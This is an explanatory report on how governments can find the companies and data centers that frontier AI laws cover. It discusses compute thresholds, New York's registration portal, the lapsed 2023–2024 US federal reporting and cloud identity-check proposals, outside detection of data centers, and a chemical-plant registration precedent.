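# Identifying the developers and data centers that frontier AI rules would cover

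## What a regulator must find, and how it can learn of it

Frontier AI rules are laws that put duties on the companies training the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The duties vary, but they usually include publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents to the government. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws. The laws define the companies they cover but don't name them, so a regulator has to identify which companies meet the definition.

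New York opened a web portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register before 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state already knew about those two companies. It can also act against a company that fails to register, though a spokeswoman gave no details of how. To do so, it would first have to know that the company was training a model of the relevant size. Australia, which is at an earlier stage, announced a frontier AI regulator the same day, but the announcement contained no thresholds for deciding which companies or models fall in scope, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman.

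### Training runs and compute thresholds

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. In a training run, computers process an enormous amount of text or other data and gradually adjust the parameters so that the model learns from it. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform during a run, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

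In a worked example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. One A100 would need roughly 530,000 weeks to reach that threshold, and 25,000 would need about 21 weeks, if every chip ran at full speed the whole time, which does not happen. Newer chips are several times faster and would need much less time.

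A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". A 2023 US federal reporting rule and the later state laws set the threshold at 10^26.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that people often discover a system's capabilities only after training it, and sometimes only after release. A developer can estimate the operation count before training begins. The count also roughly tracks capability, and Heim and Koessler argue that it is hard to game, because a company might tune its model to score low on a particular test, but if it cuts the compute while keeping its methods the same, it gets a weaker model. They estimate that renting the chips for 10^26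 operations costs about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million, in 2024 prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments, so a high threshold mostly spares universities and small firms. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data, which makes compute useful for finding developers as well as for deciding which developers to cover.

Compute is only a loose indicator of danger. It correlates with a model's error rate in training, which correlates with ability, which correlates with risk, and none of these correlations is tight. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use the threshold as an "initial filter" to decide which models to examine, and then to test those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would rather regulate large AI companies themselves, as US law does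 in finance and insurance.

The number of companies above the threshold can grow while the law stays the same, because the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips has been doubling about every two years. People also disagree about what to count toward the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, arguing that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total. That figure is from 2024 and may be far too low for models that rely on heavy reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practices tasks and receives scores. New York counts both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The same model could therefore put a developer near the threshold under one law but not another, and an outsider would struggle to tell which laws apply because the developer holds the records needed for an exact count.

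### Developer, owner and cloud company

The company that trains a model often does not own the chips it uses. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, explain that large data centers cost so much to build that many developers rent computing time from other companies. Meta runs its own data centers, but OpenAI built its early position on a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic has used both Amazon and Google.

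Suppose a French company trains a model on chips rented from an American cloud company and housed in a Norwegian firm's building near Oslo. The developer knows what the model is for and how many operations the run took. The cloud company knows who pays the bill and how heavily the chips are being used. Heim and colleagues think it could probably tell a large training run from answering users' questions, and could estimate the compute, but could not see what data the customer was using. The building's owner knows how many megawatts the tenant draws and perhaps little else. A Norwegian inspector could therefore walk through the building without learning whose model was inside, and a French regulator could know the developer well and never hear of the run.

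A single training run also doesn't have to happen in one place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of the growing success of decentralized training, in which a developer spreads a run over many smaller computing clusters (groups of AI chips joined by fast links so that they can work together). If the clusters belong to different cloud companies, each company sees a customer of moderate size.

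### Four routes to the regulator

Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments learned of a new model when its developer announced it publicly or chose to give them advance notice. Attempts to improve on this follow four routes, which differ in who supplies the information.

**Self-declaration** means that the developer reports itself. New York's law is the plainest example. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Under the law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model above the 10^26 threshold, and a large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train one and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each firm must decide for itself whether it meets this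 definition. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue, their connections to New York and any exception they rely on. A firm could still misjudge whether it is covered, or choose not to report. Heim and colleagues doubt that self-reporting is reliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing.

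A regulator can instead ask **whoever owns the computing cluster**. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, required reports on clusters above a certain capacity as well as on training runs. The cluster threshold is a rate, measured in operations per second, and it applies whether or not training has started, so it gives the regulator early warning. It also covers clusters that only serve finished models to users, and the regulator learns about the cluster and its owner, who may be renting it to someone else.

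The third source is **intermediaries**, chiefly cloud companies. The same order directed the Commerce Department to work on a rule that would require US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. Banks have had to make these know-your-customer checks for decades as a defense against money laundering, and Heim and colleagues point out that airlines and telephone companies have similar duties. A cloud company has less reason than the developer to hide a training run, although reporting one could lose it a customer. The checks would miss developers that train models in their own data centers and never buy from a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would cover these developers by treating their computing arms as cloud providers.

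The last method is **observation from outside**, which needs nobody's cooperation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has cataloged large AI data centers from building permits, company documents and satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that these sites are detectable because their chips give off enough heat to create a distinctive thermal signature, and because they need large transmission lines, which are difficult to bury. The draft agreement also considers sending inspectors to aluminum smelters, whose heavy power supply could conceal a data center. Smaller sites are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, below which a data center starts to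 look like any other building. Satellite images also show only a roof and some cooling equipment, so a regulator needs another source to identify the developer.

### Completeness, and the two ways to be wrong

Completeness is the share of the actors a rule is meant to cover that the regulator has found. If ten companies meet a law's definition and the regulator knows of eight, its list is 80% complete. The list can also be wrong because it includes a company that the rule does not cover.

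Wrongly including a company is a nuisance but easy to detect, because the company has every reason to object and the regulator can check each name on its list. Neither of these reveals a company that was missed. A list of eight looks the same whether the true number is eight or twelve, and the regulator would need the full list to calculate how complete its own is.

How well a regulator can identify the developers and data centers a rule covers does not depend on whether the threshold is in the right place. Heim and Koessler warn that a low threshold may catch harmless models and a high one may let dangerous models through. A regulator could have a complete list of everyone covered by a badly drawn rule.

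A simulation is one case in which the total number of training runs is known, so a study can measure how many its method misses. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated power data to test a method that recognizes training from the rhythm of a site's electricity use. It caught at least 96% of runs while raising a false alarm 1% of the time, when the operator did not try to hide them. Using the method at a real data center would require somebody to install a meter, so it helps only with sites the regulator already knows about.

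It is feasible to estimate how many AI chips exist because a handful of manufacturers make nearly all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report, from Epoch AI's figures, that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, can be traced to a company that owns them. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers gives locations for only 15% of the chips. These are the best available estimates of how complete the records are, but they cover only hardware. Regulators have no similar production count from which to estimate the number of developers.

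A regulator can roughly estimate how many companies it has missed with a method ecologists use to count fish. It would take two lists made independently, multiply their lengths, and divide by the number of names on both. If eight companies have registered, an outside count has ten, and six are on both, the estimate is 8 × 10 ÷ 6, or about 13. The two lists together hold twelve names, so perhaps one company is on neither. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and it is probably too low, because a company obscure enough to be missing from one list is likely to be missing from the other.

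### A second list in practice: chemical plants

US regulators faced the same problem with chemical plants. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran a program to protect hazardous chemicals from terrorists, and it relied on the plants to report themselves. About 37,000 facilities had filed by April 2015, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Officials believed that this was most of those required to file, but the number that had not filed was unknown.

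In 2013 the officials compared their records with those of the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates many of the same sites for other reasons. They wrote to about 3,300 facilities that seemed not to have filed. Of these, 1,571 replied that they already had; the two agencies recorded facilities differently, and staff had been matching them by hand in spreadsheets. Another 361 said that the rule did not apply to them. But 1,056 turned out to be required to file. The department classed 24 of those as high-risk and was still reviewing 44 in 2015.

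The second list thus led officials to about 3% of all the facilities on file, along with a great many false alarms. They considered this a modest gain and began to reconsider the method. That may be reasonable for chemicals, since most of the late filers posed little risk. But Belfield expected frontier AI regulation to concern only five to ten of the biggest companies, so missing one could mean missing a tenth of them or more. A second list would also be harder to find for AI, because no other agency already keeps files on everyone who trains large models. The closest substitute is probably cloud companies' customer records.

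Facilities that register may also file inaccurate information. GAO checked a sample of filings and estimated that 44% of the facilities with a toxic release threat had misreported how far a poisonous cloud could travel. The department based its risk ratings on that distance.

Five questions are enough to describe the chemical program, and they apply to any scheme for finding AI developers: who must act, what triggers the duty, what the regulator learns, who checks, and who is left out. A chemical facility had to act if it held any of 322 listed substances above a set quantity, which was 10,000 pounds for butane. The department learned the facility's name, its location and what it stored, and checked by comparing its files with those of other agencies and a few states. Congress had excluded public water and wastewater facilities by statute, so comparing lists could not have brought them in.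 GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) counted more than 1,600 of them.

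## The US federal reporting rule for AI developers and computing clusters

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the most direct attempt so far to make both AI developers and the owners of computing clusters report to a national government. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from both groups (Federal Register, 2023).

Companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them, had to file the first kind of report. These were broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The companies had to keep the government informed about their training plans, who held the models' parameters, and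 how they protected the training process and the parameters from attack. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior and other flaws.

The second duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report its existence, location and computing power. A cloud company with such a cluster had to report it even if the company had never trained a model. A separate clause covered cloud companies' foreign customers.

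A company can't easily tell whether its unfinished model is "potentially" dangerous, so the order set numerical triggers for the Commerce Department to use until the department wrote its own. For models, the trigger was more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The government would have had much more trouble finding developers of biological models at that scale than the handful of developers above 10^26.

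A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Two machines without a direct link could belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links connected them through other machines.

The president usually needs a law from Congress to impose duties on private companies. For this order he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct industry for national defense. Section 705 of the act allows the government to demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records and premises. The Commerce Department could therefore check what companies told it, although neither the order nor the later proposal set up an inspection program.

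### From a survey to a standing duty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. According to the Federal Register (2024), the survey went to companies already identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

According to BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys* page, which reproduces the regulation for these surveys, the Bureau sends a letter to each company the government has selected, and every person who receives a survey must answer it. A company that gets no letter doesn't have to report anything. The Bureau could therefore learn much more from the January survey about developers it already knew than about others. Surveys typically ask about suppliers and customers, though, so an answer could have led the Bureau to a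 developer it didn't know about.

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule that would have replaced this arrangement with self-declaration. Any "covered US person" would have had to report if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or if they planned to do either within six months. Covered US persons were citizens and permanent residents, anyone living in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Developers of biological models would have received a separate survey.

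Notices would have been due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each listing activities planned for the following six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had to answer within 30 days. They would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

After its first notice, a company would have had to write to the Bureau every quarter, even with nothing to report, until it had sent seven nothing-to-report letters in a row. No one else would have had to confirm that they were below the triggers. Requiring that would have made little sense, because "covered US person" included every American citizen. As a result, the Bureau could not have told whether a company that had never filed was too small or was ignoring the rule.

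Penalties would also have been weakest for companies that never notified the Bureau. Under the existing survey regulation, the Bureau can subpoena a company that fails to answer, and a court can then order it to comply. Willful failure carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. However, these penalties apply to people who have received a survey or another request for information, and the proposal would have added the new duty without changing that clause. A company that never sent a notice would never have received the Bureau's questions, so the penalties might not have applied to it. The Defense Production Act might still have covered it, and *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, described the rule as enforceable through civil and criminal penalties. But a $10,000 fine would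 do little to deter a company that can pay for a run of this size, so deterrence would have depended mostly on the threat of prison.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the triggers, which is consistent with Belfield's expectation. Zero is an odd lower bound, since the Bureau had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, but it may have chosen that figure partly because it had to keep the survey answers confidential. The Bureau also said that the order's threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a public count by Epoch AI.

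### What 10^20 operations per second means in chips and days

The number of chips needed to reach the cluster trigger depends on their numerical precision, meaning how many bits a chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are faster to process but less exact. US export rules rate chips by "total processing performance", which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates a later limit of 12 million on this scale with about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, so one H100 rates about 16,000. Dividing by the number of bits gives about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits. The same division doesn't work at 32 bits, because the H100's fastest circuits are built for shorter numbers. Nvidia lists about 67 trillion operations per second for ordinary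 32-bit arithmetic.

| Precision | One H100, operations per second | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 |
| 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 |
| 32-bit | 6.7 × 10^13 | about 1.5 million |

Neither the order nor the proposal specified a numerical precision. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the chip's fastest mode, which would put the trigger at 50,000 H100s. But the trigger also referred to speed "for AI training", and developers in 2024 commonly trained at 16 bits, which would put it at 100,000. The owner of 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued either that the cluster met the trigger or that it did not.

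The proposal did settle two other ambiguities. Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which the Bureau said counts as two operations. Counting it as one would have doubled the number of chips needed to reach the trigger. The Bureau also added the words "without sparsity". Sparsity is a technique in which a chip skips multiplications by zero, and Nvidia's headline speeds for the H100 assume it, which doubles them. At those speeds, 25,000 H100s would have reached the trigger in 8-bit arithmetic.

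A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at that speed. No cluster runs at its maximum for long. At a third of that speed, the same run takes about 35 days.

The two triggers were therefore badly matched. A cluster of 30,000 H100s reaches 3 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, and at a third of that speed it would complete a run of 10^26 operations in under four months. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, although it could train a model that the rule covered. To catch every cluster capable of such a run in six months, under the same assumptions, the Bureau would have needed a trigger of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second (roughly 19,000 H100s), a fifth of the one it proposed.

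The Bureau also changed the definition of a cluster in two ways, without explaining either in its notice. It raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with older networking. This probably mattered little, because a cluster of the older A100 chips would have needed some 320,000 of them to reach 10^20 operations per second. More importantly, the Bureau dropped the requirement that the machines sit in a single data center, so an owner could no longer avoid reporting by dividing a cluster between neighboring buildings. The proposed regulation still referred to "data center networking", however, and it is unclear whether links between distant sites would have qualified.

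### The comments

The Bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. Most of the industry's objections concerned workload. The Bureau had estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, which for 15 companies comes to 333 hours each, or about 83 per quarterly report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) argued that the estimate was too low, because a single report would need input from lawyers, engineers, red-team testers and the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing. The Chamber asked for annual reports. The Bureau had defended the quarterly schedule as a way to get timely information while letting companies plan ahead.

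The trade associations had a stronger case on security. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" but proposed to collect the notices by email. SIIA, an association of nearly 400 software and information companies, pointed out in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that encrypting an attachment does little good if the sender emails the password separately to the same inbox. It suggested a secure portal, like the one another federal agency uses for software suppliers. The existing regulation makes survey answers confidential and unauthorized disclosure a crime, but that does not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a mailbox. A list of every large training run planned for the next six months, with details of how each company guards its models, would have been an obvious target.

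On thresholds, technology companies mainly asked for a common way to count. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) recommended the method that the Frontier Model Forum, a group set up by leading AI developers, had developed for measuring training compute. It also complained that the definition of a "training run" was unclear. The definition matters because the order had applied to any *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposal applied to any *training run* above that figure and defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations on initial training and the same again on reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold. But if the developer treated the two stages as separate runs, neither would have triggered the proposed rule.

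In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to any use of compute thresholds because they may miss models that perform very well with less compute. She also worried about the burden on open-source projects. The Bureau had partly conceded the point about thresholds when it promised to update its technical conditions as the technology advanced, but an updated threshold would still have missed capable models trained with little compute.

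The sharpest legal objection came from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group that asked the Bureau to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law and that AI is not an emergency. The Bureau based its case on the needs of the defense industry. It said manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software, so the government needs to know which companies can build advanced models, whether those models are reliable enough for military use, and what an adversary could do with a stolen copy.

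Bullock thought that the Bureau would probably have won in court. Congress has widened the act's definition of "national defense" to include energy, homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from weapons production. He acknowledged that a permanent reporting duty was new, since earlier surveys under Section 705 had been one-time studies of an industry, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994. But he expected that only a company subject to the rule could sue, and the leading developers showed no interest in doing so. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer and better security, and OpenAI wanted the Bureau to limit what it collected and how it could use it.

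The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, submitted the comment that dealt most directly with finding companies. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed that the Bureau keep a registry of large collections of advanced chips in the United States. Chipmakers would report large sales and the buyers, cloud companies would report what was in their data centers, and developers would report the hardware they had used for each run. Employees could confidentially report misleading filings by their company. Later, security features built into the chips could confirm their approximate location.

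This would have given the Bureau several lists to compare. A chipmaker would have had records of its sales to a developer that never filed. But many more companies would have had to report, most of them with no connection to frontier training. Resold chips would also have been difficult to follow, so Chaudhry wanted buyers to report large resales. The Bureau never published a final rule, so it never had to formally answer this or any other comment.

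### Whom the rule would have missed

The rule would have applied to US persons, including their operations abroad, but not to foreign companies that trained their models outside the United States. A French developer renting American-owned chips near Oslo, for example, would not have had to report to the Bureau. The American cloud company would have had to report the cluster if it was large enough, but it would not have had to name the tenant.

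The rule could also have missed clusters that US companies owned through foreign subsidiaries. The definition covered the foreign branches of US organizations, which are legally part of their parents, but it did not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies formed under another country's law. A US company that bought a cluster through an Irish subsidiary could have argued that nobody needed to report it. A foreign company's US subsidiary would have been covered because it is formed under US law.

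The rule was limited to US persons partly because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which concerns the capacity of American industry. The survey regulation also allows the Bureau to exempt anyone with no physical presence in the United States. A rule covering foreign developers would have been hard to enforce against a company with no American office or assets.

Decentralized training would also have avoided the duty to report clusters. Under the order's original definition, ten clusters of 10^19 operations per second in ten data centers counted separately, and each fell below the reporting threshold. The proposal's looser definition might have combined them if fast enough links joined them, but not if the links were slower or the clusters belonged to different cloud companies. A US developer that used all ten would still have had to report the training run itself, so this gap mattered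 most where the developer was foreign or trying to avoid detection.

Requiring reports from both developers and cluster owners could have helped expose a developer that failed to report, because a developer without its own cluster must rent one. If an owner reported a cluster that no developer reported using, the Bureau could have asked who the tenant was. But the proposal made little use of this. The four topics that the Bureau's questions had to cover concerned models, their security and their risks. None covered which cluster a developer had used, and none specifically covered a cluster's location or computing power, which the order had required. This may have been only a drafting oversight, since the Bureau was free to add questions. The high reporting threshold for clusters was a more serious obstacle, because a developer could have rented a smaller cluster that its owner did not have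 to report.

A fixed threshold also excludes different companies over time, and the Bureau expected more companies to cross this one. Raising it would have kept the list short but dropped companies that had been on it. Leaving it unchanged would have brought in more companies each year, and the Bureau would have been least likely to already know the newest ones.

### Revocation, and federal reporting in late 2026

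President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new administration's policy. Bullock had predicted in October 2024 that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped them.

The proposal, which would have added a Section 702.7 to the federal survey regulations, then lapsed. On 20 July 2026, those regulations still ended at Section 702.6 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of its commerce regulations. The Bureau does not seem to have published a formal withdrawal.

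There is also no public account of who received the January 2024 survey or what they answered. The confidentiality rule comes from the Defense Production Act, so it survived the revocation and presumably still protects the answers. The rule prevents outsiders from checking how complete the Bureau's list was. Any information the Bureau collected is now nearly three years old.

Section 705 and the survey regulation remain in place, so the Bureau could send AI companies another survey without a new law from Congress. That survey would again reach only the companies the Bureau chose.

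The federal government has since asked AI companies for other kinds of information. Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) reported that a federal task force formed in October had told AI laboratories to report incidents. Incident reports are not a record of who is training models, and the task force can only follow up with laboratories it has heard of. The same month, DiMolfetta (2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*) described a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. At the start of December it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI after the midterm elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

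There appears to be no general federal duty to report a computing cluster in late 2026. The closest thing is an export rule that the Bureau released in mid-November, which restricts the computing power that data centers can provide to companies based in China and other restricted countries. It also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt from these licenses but must report monthly, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten. Under this rule, an American company must file monthly reports if it brings advanced chips into a data center in Malaysia, but not if it installs the same chips in Texas.

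## Identity checks on the customers of cloud providers

The federal reporting rule gave the government little power over foreign developers that rented American computers from abroad. Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110 was meant to reach those developers through their cloud providers. On 29 January 2024, three days after sending its survey to developers, the Commerce Department published a proposed rule to implement that section.

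### The January 2024 proposal

Most of the proposal was about foreign hackers who rent American servers, not AI. They were the subject of Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that a hacker can open an account, carry out an attack and move to another rented server before investigators learn who it was. Resellers make this worse, because a foreign company that buys computing capacity in bulk and rents it out may not keep track of who its customers are. The 2021 order told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, and President Biden's 2023 order added checks on resellers' customers and reports on AI training.

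The proposal applied to US providers of infrastructure as a service, including those offering it as a free trial. These providers rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The Bureau estimated that about 25 companies sold such services directly and that four large ones dominated the market. It reached its upper estimate of 1,837 by assuming that every US telecommunications reseller might also resell cloud services.

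Each provider would have had to write and follow a "customer identification program". Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have collected the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning any individual who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25% of it. The provider could have chosen how to check these details, as long as it reached a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Its program would have had to set out when it would refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer whose identity it could not verify. It would have kept the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

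Once a provider had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, no other part of the rule applied to that account. The government's two proposals therefore split the reporting, with American developers reporting themselves and cloud companies reporting foreign developers. If an American developer had ignored its duty to report, its cloud company would not have had to report the developer.

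Providers had a separate duty to report AI training. It applied when a provider had "knowledge" of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The provider then had to give the department the customer's identity, contact and payment details and disclose that the training run existed. The deadline was 15 calendar days, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024).

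The Bureau took its definition of knowledge from export law, where it includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by refusing to look. Providers would also have had to certify their identity-check programs every year and describe the tools they used to detect large training runs, and the Bureau could have demanded an audit. The Bureau could have exempted a provider with an approved program against abuse from the identity checks, but the provider would still have had to report training runs.

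The proposal treated American resellers as providers. It required American companies that supplied foreign resellers to make each reseller run an identification program and pass on reports of training runs. A supplier that knew a reseller had not fixed a deficient program had to end the relationship within 30 days.

Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies did not count as US providers, because several commenters had argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order. An American company renting chips near Oslo to the French developer would have had to report a large enough training run. If the developer rented them from the company's Norwegian subsidiary instead, there might have been no report, unless the subsidiary held an account with its parent and so counted as a foreign reseller.

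### Which models would have counted

The proposal covered models that met the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model, or had other "technical parameters of concern", and that could help with cyber operations such as finding software vulnerabilities or deceiving people into giving up passwords. It did not say how large a model had to be. The department would publish the precise conditions later in binding interpretive rules, which it could update as the technology changed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture all sufficiently large models, since a capable general-purpose model can usually help with some part of a cyberattack.

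In the meantime, the order used the same thresholds it applied to American companies, 10^26 operations for the model and 10^20 operations per second for the cluster. American companies had to report if they met either threshold, but cloud providers had to report a foreign customer's training run only if it met both. At a third of their maximum 16-bit speed, 40,000 rented H100s would pass 10^26 operations in about three months. But even at maximum speed they would fall short of 10^20 operations per second, so the provider would not have had to report the run.

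A provider would have violated the proposed rule by failing to report a training run that it knew about or should have known about. Penalties would have been much heavier than those for ignoring a federal survey, because the proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law, the basis for most US sanctions, allows criminal fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for willful violations.

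The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the proposal. When President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, he also ended its instruction to collect reports on AI training. The revocation did not cancel his 2021 order, so the department could probably return to the identity checks without a new order.

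### The case for asking cloud companies

Researchers made a broader argument for such checks, focused mainly on AI rather than hackers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government work with cloud companies to identify customers developing high-risk frontier models. The scheme would need a compute threshold that officials could adjust over time, clear rules on what cloud companies must record and report, and government staff with the skill to run and enforce it. It would also need cooperation with other countries, since customers could otherwise go elsewhere. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold set to burden developers outside frontier AI as little as possible. The Commerce proposal, by contrast, would have checked the identity of every foreign customer, including someone renting one small server.

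*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, proposes a larger role for cloud companies. Besides keeping records and reporting, the companies would protect the models on their machines from theft, help verify what customers said about their training runs, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Cutting off customers would give a government some leverage over a developer outside its jurisdiction, because the developer's cloud company may be inside it.

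How much identity checks would reveal depends on what a cloud company can see. The company needs some information for billing, including the customer's account and payment details, the type and number of chips, and how long the customer had them. It also monitors its equipment for faults, so it will usually have readings of power use, temperature and traffic between machines. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Answering users' questions usually involves smaller groups of chips, whose load rises and falls with the time of day.

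The cloud company cannot learn from any of this what the model is for. Customers encrypt their data, and their contracts usually forbid the company from inspecting it. A model for designing proteins and a model for writing computer code could look much alike to the company. The Bureau seems to have recognized this difficulty, since it asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model.

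Reinforcement learning makes the readings harder to interpret, because generating an answer takes the same kind of computation whether the answer goes to a user or to a scoring program. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, more of their training may look like ordinary use of a model.

### Estimating training compute from a bill

A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 120 days gets 57.6 million chip-hours (20,000 × 24 × 120). At 16-bit precision, an H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. The customer could therefore perform at most about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, roughly twice the threshold in the 2023 order.

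The real total will be lower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At half the maximum speed it is about 1.04 × 10^26, just over the threshold, and at a third it is 6.9 × 10^25, well under. The provider cannot tell from the bill alone which is right, though power readings would help.

The customer may also have used the chips for several things. If it spent a fifth of the time on failed experiments and a smaller model, even the estimate at half speed drops to 8.3 × 10^25. But the customer may have done part of the training with another cloud company, in which case neither company could add up the total. A government receiving reports from both could, but only if each company's share was large enough to trigger a report.

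The ceiling is still useful for ruling customers out. At 16 bits, 10^26 operations take at least 27.8 million H100-hours, so a customer who has used fewer cannot have reached the threshold on those chips alone. At 8 bits the minimum is half that. A cloud company could apply this test to its billing records without looking at what its customers were doing, then ask the very few who remained what they were training.

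### Cost, privacy and customers who leave

The Bureau estimated that its proposal would cost the industry between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how many resellers the rule would cover. Nearly all of the estimated cost came from running identification programs for ordinary customers. The Bureau estimated that reporting a training run would take about 20 minutes on average, but that seems to leave out the work of detecting the run. A scheme limited to customers with millions of chip-hours would cost far less, and a company that rents out 20,000 chips for four months almost certainly knows who its customer is already.

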